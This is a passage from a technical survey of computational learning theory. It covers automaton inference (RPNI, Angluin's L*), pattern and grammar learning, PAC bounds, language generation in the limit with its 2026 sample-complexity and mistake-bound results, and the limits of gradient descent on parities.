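The two remaining states form the correct automaton for Even-b. The five strings are a characteristic sample for RPNI, so adding more correct examples doesn't change the language it finds, but removing one can. Without the negative example *b*, every merge succeeds and the learner guesses the language of all strings. Without *bab*, the learner has no evidence of where an *a* after a *b* should lead, so its automaton has no transition there.

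One can build a characteristic sample for any automaton in the same way. The sample needs a short string leading to each state, a string that uses each transition, and strings that tell different states apart. For any two different states of an automaton with n states, some continuation shorter than n symbols is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so the strings can all be short. For 10 states and two letters, about 440 strings of fewer than 20 symbols each are enough, while there are 10²³ automata of that size to enumerate.

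RPNI also runs in polynomial time, because the tree has at most one more state than the total number of symbols in the positive examples, and RPNI tries to merge each pair of states at most once. A learner in Gold's model can rerun RPNI on all the data so far after each new example. Every labelled stream eventually includes the characteristic sample, after which the learner never changes the language it guesses.

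This does not contradict the NP-hardness results, because RPNI doesn't always find the smallest automaton. On the strings from the colouring proof, it gives each point the first colour that no linked point has yet received, and never changes it. Suppose four points in a row are numbered 1, 3, 4 and 2, with links only between neighbours. Points 1 and 2 get the same colour, point 3 needs a second, and point 4 needs a third. RPNI ends up with four states, counting one for missing transitions, although two colours and three states would have been enough.

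A characteristic sample prevents such mistakes because it contains, for each wrong merge, an example that rules it out immediately. The learner can then accept the first merge that fits the sample and never reconsider it. The automata of Kearns and Valiant also have short characteristic samples, but an eavesdropper who could produce one in polynomial time without the key could run RPNI on it and break the code.

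The size of the characteristic sample also depends on how we describe the languages. De la Higuera proves that nondeterministic automata do not meet his definition, even though they accept the same languages as deterministic ones. One reason is that the shortest string a small nondeterministic automaton rejects can be extremely long. For example, an automaton can have a loop of states for each of the ten primes from 2 to 29, with as many states as the prime, and choose a loop at the start. Each loop accepts a string of *a*'s unless its length is a multiple of that loop's prime. The automaton has 130 states and also accepts the empty string. The shortest string it rejects has 6,469,693,230 *a*'s, the product of the ten primes. To distinguish this automaton from one that accepts every string of *a*'s, the data must include a string at least that long. Using deterministic automata avoids the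 problem only because the target itself would then need billions of states.

### Learning by asking questions

A learner can also collect the data it needs by asking questions. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, uses two kinds. In a *membership question*, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the target. In an *equivalence question*, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if the automaton is wrong, the teacher must give a string that it misclassifies.

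L* keeps a table with a row for each beginning it has considered and a column for each continuation. Each entry records whether the beginning followed by the continuation is in the language. Beginnings with different rows must lead to different states. Suppose the target language is the set of strings in which the number of *b*'s is a multiple of three.

1. The learner asks about the empty string, *a* and *b*. The first two are in and *b* is out, so *b* needs a second state. It then asks about *ba* and *bb*, which are both out.
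2. It can't yet distinguish *b*, *ba* and *bb*, so it proposes an automaton with two states that accepts the strings without any *b*. The teacher rejects this and gives *bbb* as a counterexample.
3. The learner adds *bbb* and its beginnings to the table. So far *b* and *bb* have the same row, but adding another *b* to each gives *bb*, which is out, and *bbb*, which is in. The learner therefore adds *b* as a new column.

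| Beginning | Nothing added | *b* added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | in | out |
| *b* | out | out |
| *bb* | out | in |
| *bbb* | in | out |

There are now three different rows. The string *bbb* has the same row as the empty string, so it leads back to the start state. The learner fills in rows for these beginnings followed by one more letter to find the remaining transitions. It then proposes the correct three-state automaton, after 14 membership questions and two equivalence questions in all.

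Every counterexample leads to at least one new row that differs from the others, and the number of different rows can never exceed the number of states n in the smallest correct automaton. L* therefore asks at most n equivalence questions. If the alphabet has k letters and the longest counterexample has m symbols, the size of the table limits the number of membership questions to

(k + 1) × (n + m(n − 1)) × n

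Angluin's L* algorithm needs at most 5,700 membership queries to learn a deterministic finite automaton with 10 states and a two-letter alphabet, if counterexamples have up to 20 symbols. Its total running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

L* needs both membership and equivalence questions. An automaton with n + 2 states can accept one secret string of n symbols and reject all others. Angluin shows that a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions to find that string if the teacher answers equivalence questions with only yes or no. For 40 symbols, this is more than a trillion questions. Counterexamples make the problem easy, because the learner can propose an automaton that rejects everything, and the teacher then has to reveal the string. Equivalence questions alone are not enough for automata either, according to a result of Angluin's that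 Pitt and Warmuth cite.

In practice, few teachers can answer an equivalence question. Angluin suggests testing the proposed automaton on random labelled strings and accepting it if it gets all of them right. For the final automaton to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to test the i-th proposal on

(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

strings. With ε and δ both 1 percent, this is 530 strings for the first proposal and 1,154 for the tenth. The learner is then no longer certain to be exactly right, and it may miss a password entirely.

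Kearns and Valiant note that this version of L* shows how much membership questions help. Learning small automata from random examples alone is as hard as breaking the codes they consider, but adding membership questions makes it possible in polynomial time. In the cryptographic setting, a membership question amounts to asking the holder of the key to decrypt a message that the eavesdropper chooses.

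A researcher can also answer membership questions by running a program whose code cannot be inspected. In 2015, Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll used this kind of learning to infer automata for implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and found new security flaws in three of them. Researchers have also used L* to inspect trained neural networks.

### Patterns and context-free grammars

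Checking whether a pattern fits some given data is NP-hard in general. Steffen Lange and colleagues explain that Angluin's original learner for the pattern languages is therefore not efficient unless P = NP. Lange and Rolf Wiehagen designed a fast learner that avoids this check. It ignores strings longer than its current guess and adopts any shorter string as its new guess. If a string has the same length as the guess, the learner compares the two symbol by symbol, keeping the symbols that agree and putting a variable wherever they differ. Two positions get the same variable if they have the same pair of differing symbols, one from the guess and one from the new string.

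Suppose the target is the pattern *axbx*.

| Example | Comparison with the current guess | New guess |
|---|---|---|
| *ababba* | None | *ababba* |
| *aaba* | Shorter | *aaba* |
| *abbb* | Same length; *a* against *b* in the second and fourth places | *axbx* |

The guess *aaba* doesn't fit the first example, but the learner ignores this. The shortest strings of the language are formed by replacing each variable with a single letter, so they have the same length as the pattern and contain all the information needed to identify it. Lange and colleagues report Zeugmann's formula for the minimum number of these strings needed if they are well chosen. For a pattern with v different variables over an alphabet of s letters, it is log_s(s + v − 1), rounded down, plus one. With 100 variables, seven strings are enough over two letters and only two over 26 letters. A larger alphabet reduces the number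 needed because more variables can take different letters in the same string.

Patterns are also easy to learn with the right questions. Angluin's learner asks only whether the language of a proposed pattern contains the target language. It finds the length by asking about *x*, *xy*, *xyz* and so on, then tests each letter in each position, and finally tests each pair of positions for a repeated variable. For a pattern of 20 symbols over 26 letters, this takes at most 731 questions. With membership, equivalence and subset questions instead, any learner can need more than a million, because a pattern with no variables generates only one string, which the learner may have to find by guessing.

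Context-free grammars are harder to learn than patterns or automata. De la Higuera proves that they have no characteristic samples of polynomial length, even with labelled data. No algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars generate the same language, so, as with the linear-time functions, no computable function of the grammars' size bounds the length of the shortest string that distinguishes them. Angluin gives a polynomial-time learner for grammars with a limited number of symbols to expand in each rule, but its teacher must know the grammar's internal categories. For English, the learner might ask whether a string of words is a noun phrase, as well as whether it is a sentence.

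Clark and Eyraud (2007) instead restrict the class to the *substitutable languages*, in which two strings that can replace each other in one context can do so in every context. One example is the language whose strings are some number of *a*'s, then a *c*, then the same number of *b*'s. From the positive examples *c* and *acb*, the learner concludes that they are interchangeable. It can then replace the *c* in *acb* with *acb* to get *aacbb*, and repeating this step gives the whole infinite language.

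The restriction is severe. If we remove the *c*, the language is no longer substitutable. Both *ab* and *aabb* belong to it, so *a* and *aab* can each come before *b*. But *a* can also come before *abb*, while *aab* can't, because *aababb* is not in the language. Natural languages break the rule easily. In English, "he is sleeping" and "he is tall" are both sentences, but words that can both follow "he is" can't always replace each other in a phrase like "a tall man".

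Here too, very short grammars that generate very long strings are a problem. Eyraud and Heinz note that this learner's characteristic sample can be too long for de la Higuera's definition, but is short enough for the later standard, which is based on the smallest set of strings that together use every rule of the grammar.

### Automata with hundreds of states

Real data rarely come from a teacher who knows the characteristic sample. The Abbadingo One contest, which Kevin Lang and Barak Pearlmutter organised in 1997, tested how well learners could do with random strings instead. The targets were random automata over two letters, with about 65 to 520 states. The training data had about 1,500 to 3,500 labelled strings for the smallest targets and 32,500 to 87,500 for the largest. To solve a problem, a contestant had to label at least 99 percent of a set of new strings correctly.

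Enumeration is infeasible at this scale, because there are more than 10²⁸⁰⁰ tables for automata with 500 states. RPNI also has difficulty, because it tries merges in a fixed order. Early in that order, random data may contain no example that rules out a wrong merge, and one early mistake can make all the later merges wrong. Rodney Price, one of the two winners, used a method called *evidence-driven state merging*. It scores each possible merge by counting how many labels agree when the two parts of the tree are laid on top of each other, and makes the highest-scoring merge first. A merge with many matching labels is less likely to be a coincidence than one that has no conflicts only because there is little to compare.

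The method solved problems with about 500 states, but nobody solved the larger problems with the sparsest data during the contest. Dumitru and colleagues list the method and RPNI among the polynomial-time algorithms that find the smallest automaton when the sample is characteristic. It isn't guaranteed to do so on other samples, and an automaton that labels 99 percent of random strings correctly may still define the wrong language.

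Later learners often combine merging with an exact search. In 2010, Marijn Heule and Sicco Verwer translated the search for the smallest automaton into a colouring problem, the reverse of the step in Zhang's proof, and then into a logical formula for a general-purpose solver. The search can still take exponential time, but modern solvers handle many formulas much faster than the worst case. On large problems, their method first makes some evidence-driven merges to shrink the tree, so the automaton it finds may not be the smallest. For learners that can ask questions, libraries such as LearnLib and AALpy offer L* and later algorithms that usually need fewer membership questions.

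## Asking for less than exact identification

The fast exact learners each need a special condition, such as a restricted class, well-chosen examples or a teacher who answers questions. Another approach is to keep the class large and require less than exact identification.

### Accepting a small error

PAC learning changes Gold's model in two ways. First, the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which the learner doesn't have to know, rather than chosen by an adversary. Second, the learner's hypothesis may mislabel a small fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution, and with a small probability δ it may do worse.

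For a finite class, a short calculation gives the number of examples the learner needs. Call a hypothesis bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of examples. A bad hypothesis gives the right label to one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and to m independent ones with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class has N hypotheses, the probability that any bad one fits all m examples is at most N × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

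ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

Any learner that returns a hypothesis fitting all the data therefore has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound of Singhal and colleagues for programs comes from the same calculation. There are |Σ|ᴸ programs of L symbols, so ln N is L ln |Σ|. The learner doesn't know the length of the target program in advance, so the guarantee has to cover all lengths together. If each length L gets the share δ/(2L²) of the permitted failure probability, the shares add up to less than δ. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2L²/δ) and gives the error bound quoted earlier:

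(L ln |Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

In the earlier 20-symbol example, the learner needed about 1,150 examples for an error of at most 5 percent. Any given program with a larger error has less than a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of fitting all of them, so the data can rule out every such program among the 10²⁰ candidates. For a 40-symbol program, the learner needs about 2,100 examples, but the number of candidates rises to 10⁴⁰.

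A PAC learner can also bound the error of its own guess, whereas Gold's learner can never tell how good its guess is. The bound covers programs of all lengths, so the PAC learner can apply it to the program it has found. If a program of 20 symbols fits 1,150 random examples, the learner can report an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. But the guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the examples. If the target accepts only one secret password, a hypothesis that rejects every string will probably fit the examples and have almost no error.

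The calculation assumes that the learner has found a hypothesis that fits the examples. The learner needs few examples, but finding such a hypothesis is as hard as before. For finite automata, Kearns and Valiant's result rules out any polynomial-time method if the codes they consider are secure.

### Allowing several guesses

One can instead let the learner make several guesses at once, while keeping Gold's streams and still requiring an exact answer. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, the learner outputs a list of k guesses after each positive example and succeeds if, from some point on, every list contains a correct guess.

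No learner that makes one guess at a time can identify the class that contains the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks exactly one of them. Two guesses at a time are enough if the first is always the full set and the second leaves out only the smallest number not yet seen. The first guess is right from the start if the target is the full set. If the target lacks only 7, the second guess is right once 1 to 6 have appeared.

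Two guesses are no longer enough if the class also contains every set that lacks exactly two numbers. If the learner again always includes the full set, its second guess has to cover both the sets that lack one number and the sets that lack two. After any finite amount of data, a set that lacks only 7 is hard to tell from one that lacks 7 and some very large number. Three guesses are enough, with one for the full set, one for sets that lack one number, and one for sets that lack two.

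In general, a learner can identify a class with k guesses if and only if the class splits into k parts that are each identifiable with one guess. No fixed number of guesses is enough for the regular languages, because for every k they include all the languages that lack at most k strings.

In PAC learning, a learner gains nothing by outputting a list of hypotheses instead of one, because it can test them on more random examples and keep the best. But in Gold's model, no amount of data is certain to show which hypothesis on the list is correct, so the user still has to choose.

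Random examples don't change which classes are identifiable with k guesses. If a class is identifiable, some learner's probability of having no correct guess among its k falls exponentially with the number of random examples. Otherwise, no learner can make this probability approach zero for every target and every distribution. Horning's result that random sentences are enough relies on a stronger assumption, that the learner has a list of grammars that includes the true probabilities of the sentences. Here the distribution can be any distribution over strings in the target.

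### Generating new members

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) weakens the goal in a different way. A large language model has to produce new, valid text, but it doesn't have to name the language it has learned. In the paper's model, an adversary chooses a language from a known list and presents positive examples of it in any order. After each example, the learner outputs one string. It *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, every output is a member of the language that has not yet appeared among the examples. The learner gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. All the languages have to be infinite, because the learner would run out of new members of a finite one.

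Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm achieves this for every *countable* collection of infinite languages, meaning one whose languages can be listed one by one. The algorithm needs only a way to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. The infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages both qualify, although no learner can identify either class from positive examples.

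An example shows why generating can be much easier than identifying. Let the class contain every evenly spaced sequence of integers that either increases forever from a first term or extends forever in both directions. The integers from −1 upwards, from −2 upwards and so on form an infinite chain, and the class also contains their union, the set of all integers, so no learner can identify the class. But every sequence in the class that contains 5 and 11 also contains 17, 23, 29 and so on. Once the learner has seen 5 and 11, it can output these numbers without knowing which sequence they come from.

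In other classes, no new string is ever certain to be correct. Suppose each language consists of an evenly spaced sequence of integers that increases forever, plus any finite set of stray integers. All the examples seen so far might be strays, so they don't establish that any other number belongs to the language. A generator can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers it has seen and continuing with the same spacing. Because there are only finitely many strays, the two largest numbers will eventually both come from the sequence, and so will the numbers it generates.

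The general algorithm doesn't depend on such tricks. The enumeration learner can get stuck on a language that contains the whole target and more, and its outputs may then be wrong for ever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by looking further down the list all the time, even when its current language fits. After t examples, it does the following:

1. Take the first t languages on the list and discard those that lack one of the examples.
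2. Call a remaining language *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining language before it.
3. Find the critical language furthest down the list, and output its first member that has not yet appeared.

Suppose the list begins with the set of all positive whole numbers, followed by all except 1, all except 2 and so on. The target is all except 4.

| Step | Example | Critical language used | Output |
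|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | All | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | All | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | All | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | All | 4 (wrong) |
| 5 | 6 | All except 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | All except 4 | 8 |

At step 5 the algorithm reaches the target, which is fifth on the list. Later it also considers the language "all except 9", for example, but that language is not critical because it contains 4 and so is not a subset of the target.

To see why the algorithm always succeeds, let z be the target's position in the list. Each language before z either contains the whole target or lacks some member of it, and in the second case that member eventually appears and rules out the language. Once all such languages are ruled out, every remaining language before z contains the target, so the target is critical. By definition, each critical language is a subset of the critical ones before it. The one furthest down the list is therefore either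 the target or a subset of it, so all its members are correct outputs.

The algorithm never determines which critical language is the target. Against the earlier adversary, which eventually presents every positive whole number but is always holding one back, the algorithm may keep choosing a language that lacks the number currently held back. Its guesses at the target are then wrong infinitely often, but every number it outputs is correct.

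No program can decide in general whether one infinite language is a subset of another, so in step 2 the algorithm actually compares the languages only on the first m strings, and raises m until it finds a string to output. As m rises, some languages may stop counting as critical, but none can become critical again. The choice of language therefore changes only finitely often, and the search ends.

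For a finite collection of languages, a generator can even guarantee that it makes no mistakes after a fixed number of distinct examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two languages, one with all strings and one with only the strings of even length. No fixed number of examples guarantees that a learner can identify the target, but a generator can output new even-length strings from the start, since they belong to both languages. In general, the generator outputs new strings from the intersection of all the languages that fit the data. It can run out only if this intersection is finite, so it makes no more mistakes once it has seen more distinct examples than the largest finite intersection contains.

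### How many examples a generator needs

The theorem for countable collections puts no bound on when the generator makes its last mistake. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) gives the example of a class in which each language contains everything except a finite set. A generator succeeds on this class in the limit, but for any number of steps T, the target can be a language that lacks everything the generator outputs in those steps.

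Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Generation in the Limit* that the number of examples needed for a finite family depends on how large a finite intersection of its languages can be. For context-free languages, no algorithm can compute a bound on this number, even when the family has only two languages. The proof uses strings that record the run of a Turing machine step by step. One grammar checks every other step and the other checks the steps in between, so only correct records belong to both languages. Each step in the string is followed by either of two markers, so if the machine stops after t steps, the intersection contains exactly 2ᵗ strings. A computable bound on the intersection's size would therefore limit how long the machine could run before stopping, which would solve the halting problem.

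For regular languages, a bound exists but is enormous. Suppose each language in a family F has an automaton with at most s states, over an alphabet of a letters. Then the number of examples that is always enough is

a^(s^|F|)

The bound comes from an automaton that runs all the others in parallel and has at most s^|F| states. If it accepts only finitely many strings, each must be shorter than the number of states. Any accepted string at least that long would take the automaton through some state twice, and repeating that loop would produce infinitely many accepted strings. The bound is the number of strings of length less than s^|F|.

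For three languages over two letters, each with a three-state automaton, the parallel automaton has up to 3³ = 27 states, and the bound is 2²⁷, about 134 million examples. A fourth such language raises the bound to 2⁸¹, or 2.4 × 10²⁴. Particular families may need far fewer examples, but Arenas and colleagues prove that this double-exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In the families they construct, each language limits how many blocks of one kind can occur before a block of an earlier kind. At most n blocks of the first kind can occur, then at most n of the second kind in each gap around them, and so on. Each added language makes the longest string in the intersection about n times longer.

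More restricted classes help only partly. *Locally threshold testable* languages are regular languages defined by how a string begins and ends and how often certain short pieces occur in it. The number of examples needed is only singly exponential, but even two simple languages can cause a long delay. Suppose the alphabet has 20 numbered symbols, and one language requires each even symbol at least once and allows each odd symbol at most once, while the other does the reverse. The strings in both languages are the 20! orderings of the alphabet, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. An adversary can present all of them before any string that belongs to only one of the languages. The pattern languages are identifiable from positive examples, but finite families of them can also require exponentially many examples for generation.

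Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a smaller exponent for *partially ordered* languages, whose automata can never return to a state after leaving it. When several of these automata run in parallel, the longest path without a repeated state grows with the sum of their sizes instead of the product. For two letters, three states and three languages, the bound is 2⁷ = 128 examples instead of 2²⁷. If the learner may also ask once whether a string of its choice belongs to the target, the bound falls to 32, but it still grows exponentially with the number of languages.

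### Counting mistakes instead of waiting for the last one

In the example with 20! orderings, a generator can keep outputting orderings that have not yet appeared. It has to guess between the two languages only when none are left, so it makes at most one mistake. That mistake may come after 10¹⁸ steps, but all the earlier outputs are correct.

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, therefore count mistakes. For a finite family of N languages, their generator gives each language a weight of 1 and repeats these steps:

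1. Add up, for each string that has not yet appeared, the weights of the languages that contain it. Output the string with the largest total.
2. When the next example arrives, set the weight of every language that lacks it to 0.
3. Double the weight of every language that contains the example but not the output.

The sum of all the weights starts at N and never increases. The generator could have output the example instead, so the languages containing the example had no more total weight than those containing the actual output. Step 3 therefore adds at most as much weight as step 2 removes. Each mistake doubles the target's weight, which starts at 1 and can't exceed N, so the generator makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. That is one mistake for the three automata with the bound of 134 million examples, and 19 for a million languages. For every N, some family of N languages forces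 any generator to make this many mistakes.

The halving algorithm for labels has a similar bound, but it learns after each prediction whether the prediction was right. This generator never gets that feedback, so it doubles the weights of all the languages for which its output would have been a mistake, in case one of them is the target.

For an infinite list, the generator gives the language at position i a starting weight of 1/i² and doubles the number of languages it considers at each step. If the target is at position i, the generator makes at most 3 log₂ i + log₂(π²/6) mistakes, which is 60 for a target at position one million. For finite families, a generator can make this few mistakes and also make its last one by the earliest possible deadline, but for infinite lists it sometimes can't do both. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold construct a list on which any generator that stops making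 mistakes about as early as the best known method must make a number of mistakes proportional to i.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) weakens the goal further by allowing infinitely many mistakes, provided they become increasingly rare. This weaker goal can be met for a class on which generation in the limit fails. Any such class must be too large for even an infinite list to contain all its languages.

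These results limit the number of mistakes but not the amount of computation. The weighted generator has to update the weight of every language on the list and search all unseen strings for the one with the largest total. Jimenez, Kozachinskiy and Opazo (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, ask when a fast generator can do as well. Their languages consist of strings of n bits. The generator may take time polynomial in n and the number of examples so far to produce each output, and it may make at most a polynomial number of mistakes in n.

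The parities are one class that allows this. A parity rule accepts a string if a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Given three members, the generator can make another string by writing a 1 wherever an odd number of the three have a 1. The result always obeys the rule, whatever the hidden subset is. For example, 1000, 0100 and 0010 give 1110, and all four belong to the language if the hidden subset is the first three bits. The generator runs out of new strings only when every string it can make this way has already appeared, and the next example then doubles the number it can make. For strings of n bits, this can happen at most about n times. With 100 bits, the generator therefore makes at most about 100 mistakes, although there are more than 10³⁰ possible subsets.

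The same idea works for concepts defined by lists of conditions on at most two attributes. The generator removes conditions from its list as Angluin's learner does and outputs a new item that meets every remaining condition. If no such item exists, the next example removes at least one condition.

Rules that join three attributes or their negations with "or", such as "red or round or not heavy", are much harder. With 100 attributes there are only about 1.3 million of these rules, so the weighted generator would make at most 20 mistakes. But Jimenez and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time generator can keep the number of mistakes polynomial if *one-way functions* exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

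The proof uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature by testing a list of these three-part conditions, but only the holder of the secret key can sign quickly. The adversary presents correctly signed messages, which meet every condition. A new string that also met them all would be a forgery, so a fast generator's outputs almost always break some condition. There are only polynomially many conditions, so after enough steps the generator has broken one of them many times. If that condition is the target, each of those outputs was a mistake.

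A fast PAC learner exists for these rules, so generation can be harder than PAC learning. Jimenez and colleagues also give a class for which generation is easier, under a slightly stronger assumption about one-way functions.

*On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting a generator's computation can raise its mistakes from none to exponentially many. The paper constructs a language for each secret key of λ bits. The language's i-th member pairs the number i with a random-looking value that depends on both i and the key. A generator with unlimited computation makes no mistakes, because it can search for a number at which all the keys that still fit the data happen to give the same value, and output that pair. A generator that can look up only polynomially many values per output makes exponentially many mistakes on some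 target language. The proof assumes an idealised random function that everyone can consult, and whether a real function could replace it is an open question.

### Coverage, memory and noise

A generator can be correct forever and still produce only a tiny part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, measure coverage by putting the members of the target in a fixed order and taking the fraction of the first n that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. On some classes, the coverage of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm falls towards zero. Kleinberg and Wei had earlier found an algorithm that always covers at least half. This is the best possible guarantee, because an adversary can limit any generator to about half by presenting the earliest member still available at almost every step. According to Li and colleagues,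 a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, if the adversary must fix its stream in advance.

A generator can cover almost all of a language on average and still leave large gaps. For example, it could output every whole number except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for each k, so the runs it misses grow longer and longer. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for some classes, every generator that is eventually always correct must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. If nearby strings have similar meanings, whole topics could be missing from the output.

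The generators described so far remember every example. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a generator can succeed on every countable collection while remembering only the current example. It has to output an infinite set of strings instead of a single one, because it can't tell whether a particular string has appeared before. Each string must also appear only finitely many times in the stream. Otherwise the adversary could repeat one example forever and cause the same mistake each time.

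A simple rule shows how this is possible, if we ignore computation. When the n-th string in alphabetical order arrives, the rule goes through the first n languages in order and keeps those that contain the string. It intersects them one at a time, skipping any language that would make the intersection finite, and outputs the final intersection. The rule can skip the target only if the string lies in one of finitely many finite sets, each an intersection of the target with some earlier languages. Those sets contain only finitely many strings in total, so the output lies inside the target for all strings late enough in alphabetical order.

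Limited memory reduces coverage. With five languages and no memory, a generator can guarantee that infinitely many of its output sets cover at least 1/6 of the target. Remembering the most recent examples doesn't improve this guarantee, however many the generator keeps, because the adversary can fill its memory with uninformative ones. If the generator can choose which examples to keep, the guarantee rises to 1/3 of the target with one stored example, 1/2 with two, and the whole target with three.

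A learner that remembers only its previous guess can fail to identify the target exactly, even in a class of three languages. For any finite class, though, it can still settle on a language that differs from the target in at most finitely many strings. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a similar result for regular languages when the learner knows an upper bound on the number of states. Using polynomial memory, the learner can eventually output automata that accept only strings in the target and miss at most a bounded number of them.

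Unlike the enumeration learner, generators can tolerate some false examples. Given a limit k on the number of false examples, a generator can keep every language that lacks at most k of the examples. For finite families, Butoi and Cotterell find that this adds only k times the number of languages to the bound on the number of examples. For three automata, allowing ten false strings would add 30 examples to the bound of 134 million.

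For infinite classes, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, consider generators that must make their last mistake by a time that depends only on the target, not on the order of the examples. For some classes, a single false string makes this impossible. If a class allows it with one false string, it also allows it with any larger fixed number, and every countable class allows it with one. Li and Zhang also report a result of Mehrotra and colleagues on streams with infinitely many false strings. Generation in the limit is still possible for every countable class if the fraction of false strings approaches zero, but if the fraction does not, this no longer holds for every countable class.

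## Replacing enumeration with gradient descent

Most of the learners in the previous section still work through a list of candidates, even though they no longer have to identify the target exactly. Gradient descent replaces the list with a model whose numerical parameters can be adjusted, and each setting of the parameters is a hypothesis. It starts from one setting, usually a random one, and improves it in small steps. The model is usually a *neural network*, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum.

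### One training step

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the model on a batch of labelled examples to get its predictions.
2. Compute the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, such as half the average squared difference between prediction and label.
3. Compute the *gradient*, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.
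4. Multiply each entry of the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtract the result from the corresponding parameter.

Suppose the model has one parameter w and predicts w × x, and the only example is x = 2 with the label 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 8 and the gradient is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 1.8, then to 2.28, and continues towards the correct value, 3. Each step removes 40 percent of the remaining distance. If each batch is a small random sample of the data, the method is called *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD).

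The usual algorithm for step 3, backpropagation, works backwards through the layers and finds all the entries of the gradient together. This takes only a few times as long as making the predictions. For a network with a million parameters and a batch of 100 examples, one training step takes roughly 600 million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the network has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. An enumeration learner might have to test them one by one, but the computation in a training step grows only with the number of parameters and the size of the batch. The total computation also depends on how many steps the learner needs, which can be enormous.

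### What the theory guarantees

The standard guarantee is about the gradient. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance d changes the gradient by at most K × d, and that the learning rate is 1/K. Each step computed on the full data then lowers the loss by at least |g|²/(2K), where |g| is the length of the gradient. The loss can't fall below zero, so if it starts at ℓ, at least one of the first T steps must have

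|g|² ≤ 2Kℓ / T

With enough steps, gradient descent reaches points where the gradient is as close to zero as we like. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has a similar guarantee, but it holds on average and requires more steps.

In the example with one parameter, the gradient is zero only at the correct answer. In a neural network it can also be zero at a *local minimum*, where every small change raises the loss but a distant setting would give a lower loss, or at a *saddle point*, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

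The enumeration learner's guarantee is much stronger, because it covers every hypothesis on the list. Gradient descent follows a single path, which may never come near a correct setting even if the network has one. Unlike the enumeration learner, it may also stop with some examples still mislabelled. Some proofs show that gradient descent brings the training loss of very wide networks to zero, but they typically assume that the network's features hardly change during training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that such a theorem may explain convergence without explaining how networks learn features.

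Fitting the data is not enough for eventual correctness either. An example that contradicts the network's prediction only moves the parameters slightly and does not permanently rule out a hypothesis, so the network can repeat the mistake.

### Why parities are hard

The clearest failures occur on parities, in which the label of a bit string depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 agrees with the parity of bits 2 and 3 whenever bits 1 and 3 are equal, which is half the time. A learner that has found nine of ten hidden bits therefore predicts no better than random guessing, so its accuracy can't guide it to the tenth.

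The gradient has the same problem. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let f be the model's prediction and h the rate at which f changes with some parameter. For the squared loss, that parameter's entry in the gradient is

average of (f × h) − average of (label × h)

If the inputs are random bits, only the second average, which is the correlation between h and the target parity, depends on the target. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, they behave like perpendicular directions, so the squares of h's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of h². If h lies between −1 and 1, this total is at most 1. With N possible parities, the average squared correlation is then at most 1/N, and a typical correlation is at most about 1/√N.

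There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ parities with 10 hidden bits out of 100, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. An average over m random examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so the learner would need a batch of more than 10¹³ examples before that part exceeded the sampling error.

### Statistical queries

A learner might choose parameters for which h correlates strongly with a few parities. A proof in Michael Kearns's *statistical query* model can cover every such strategy. Instead of seeing examples, the learner in this model chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data to within a tolerance τ. Kearns designed the model to describe learners that tolerate noisy data, but the entries of a gradient are also averages of this kind.

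To see why parities are hard in this model, suppose an adversary answers the queries. Whenever the tolerance τ allows it, the adversary gives the average the learner would get if the labels were coin tosses. This answer rules out only parities whose correlation with the query exceeds τ. The squared correlations add up to at most 1, so each query rules out fewer than 1/τ² parities.

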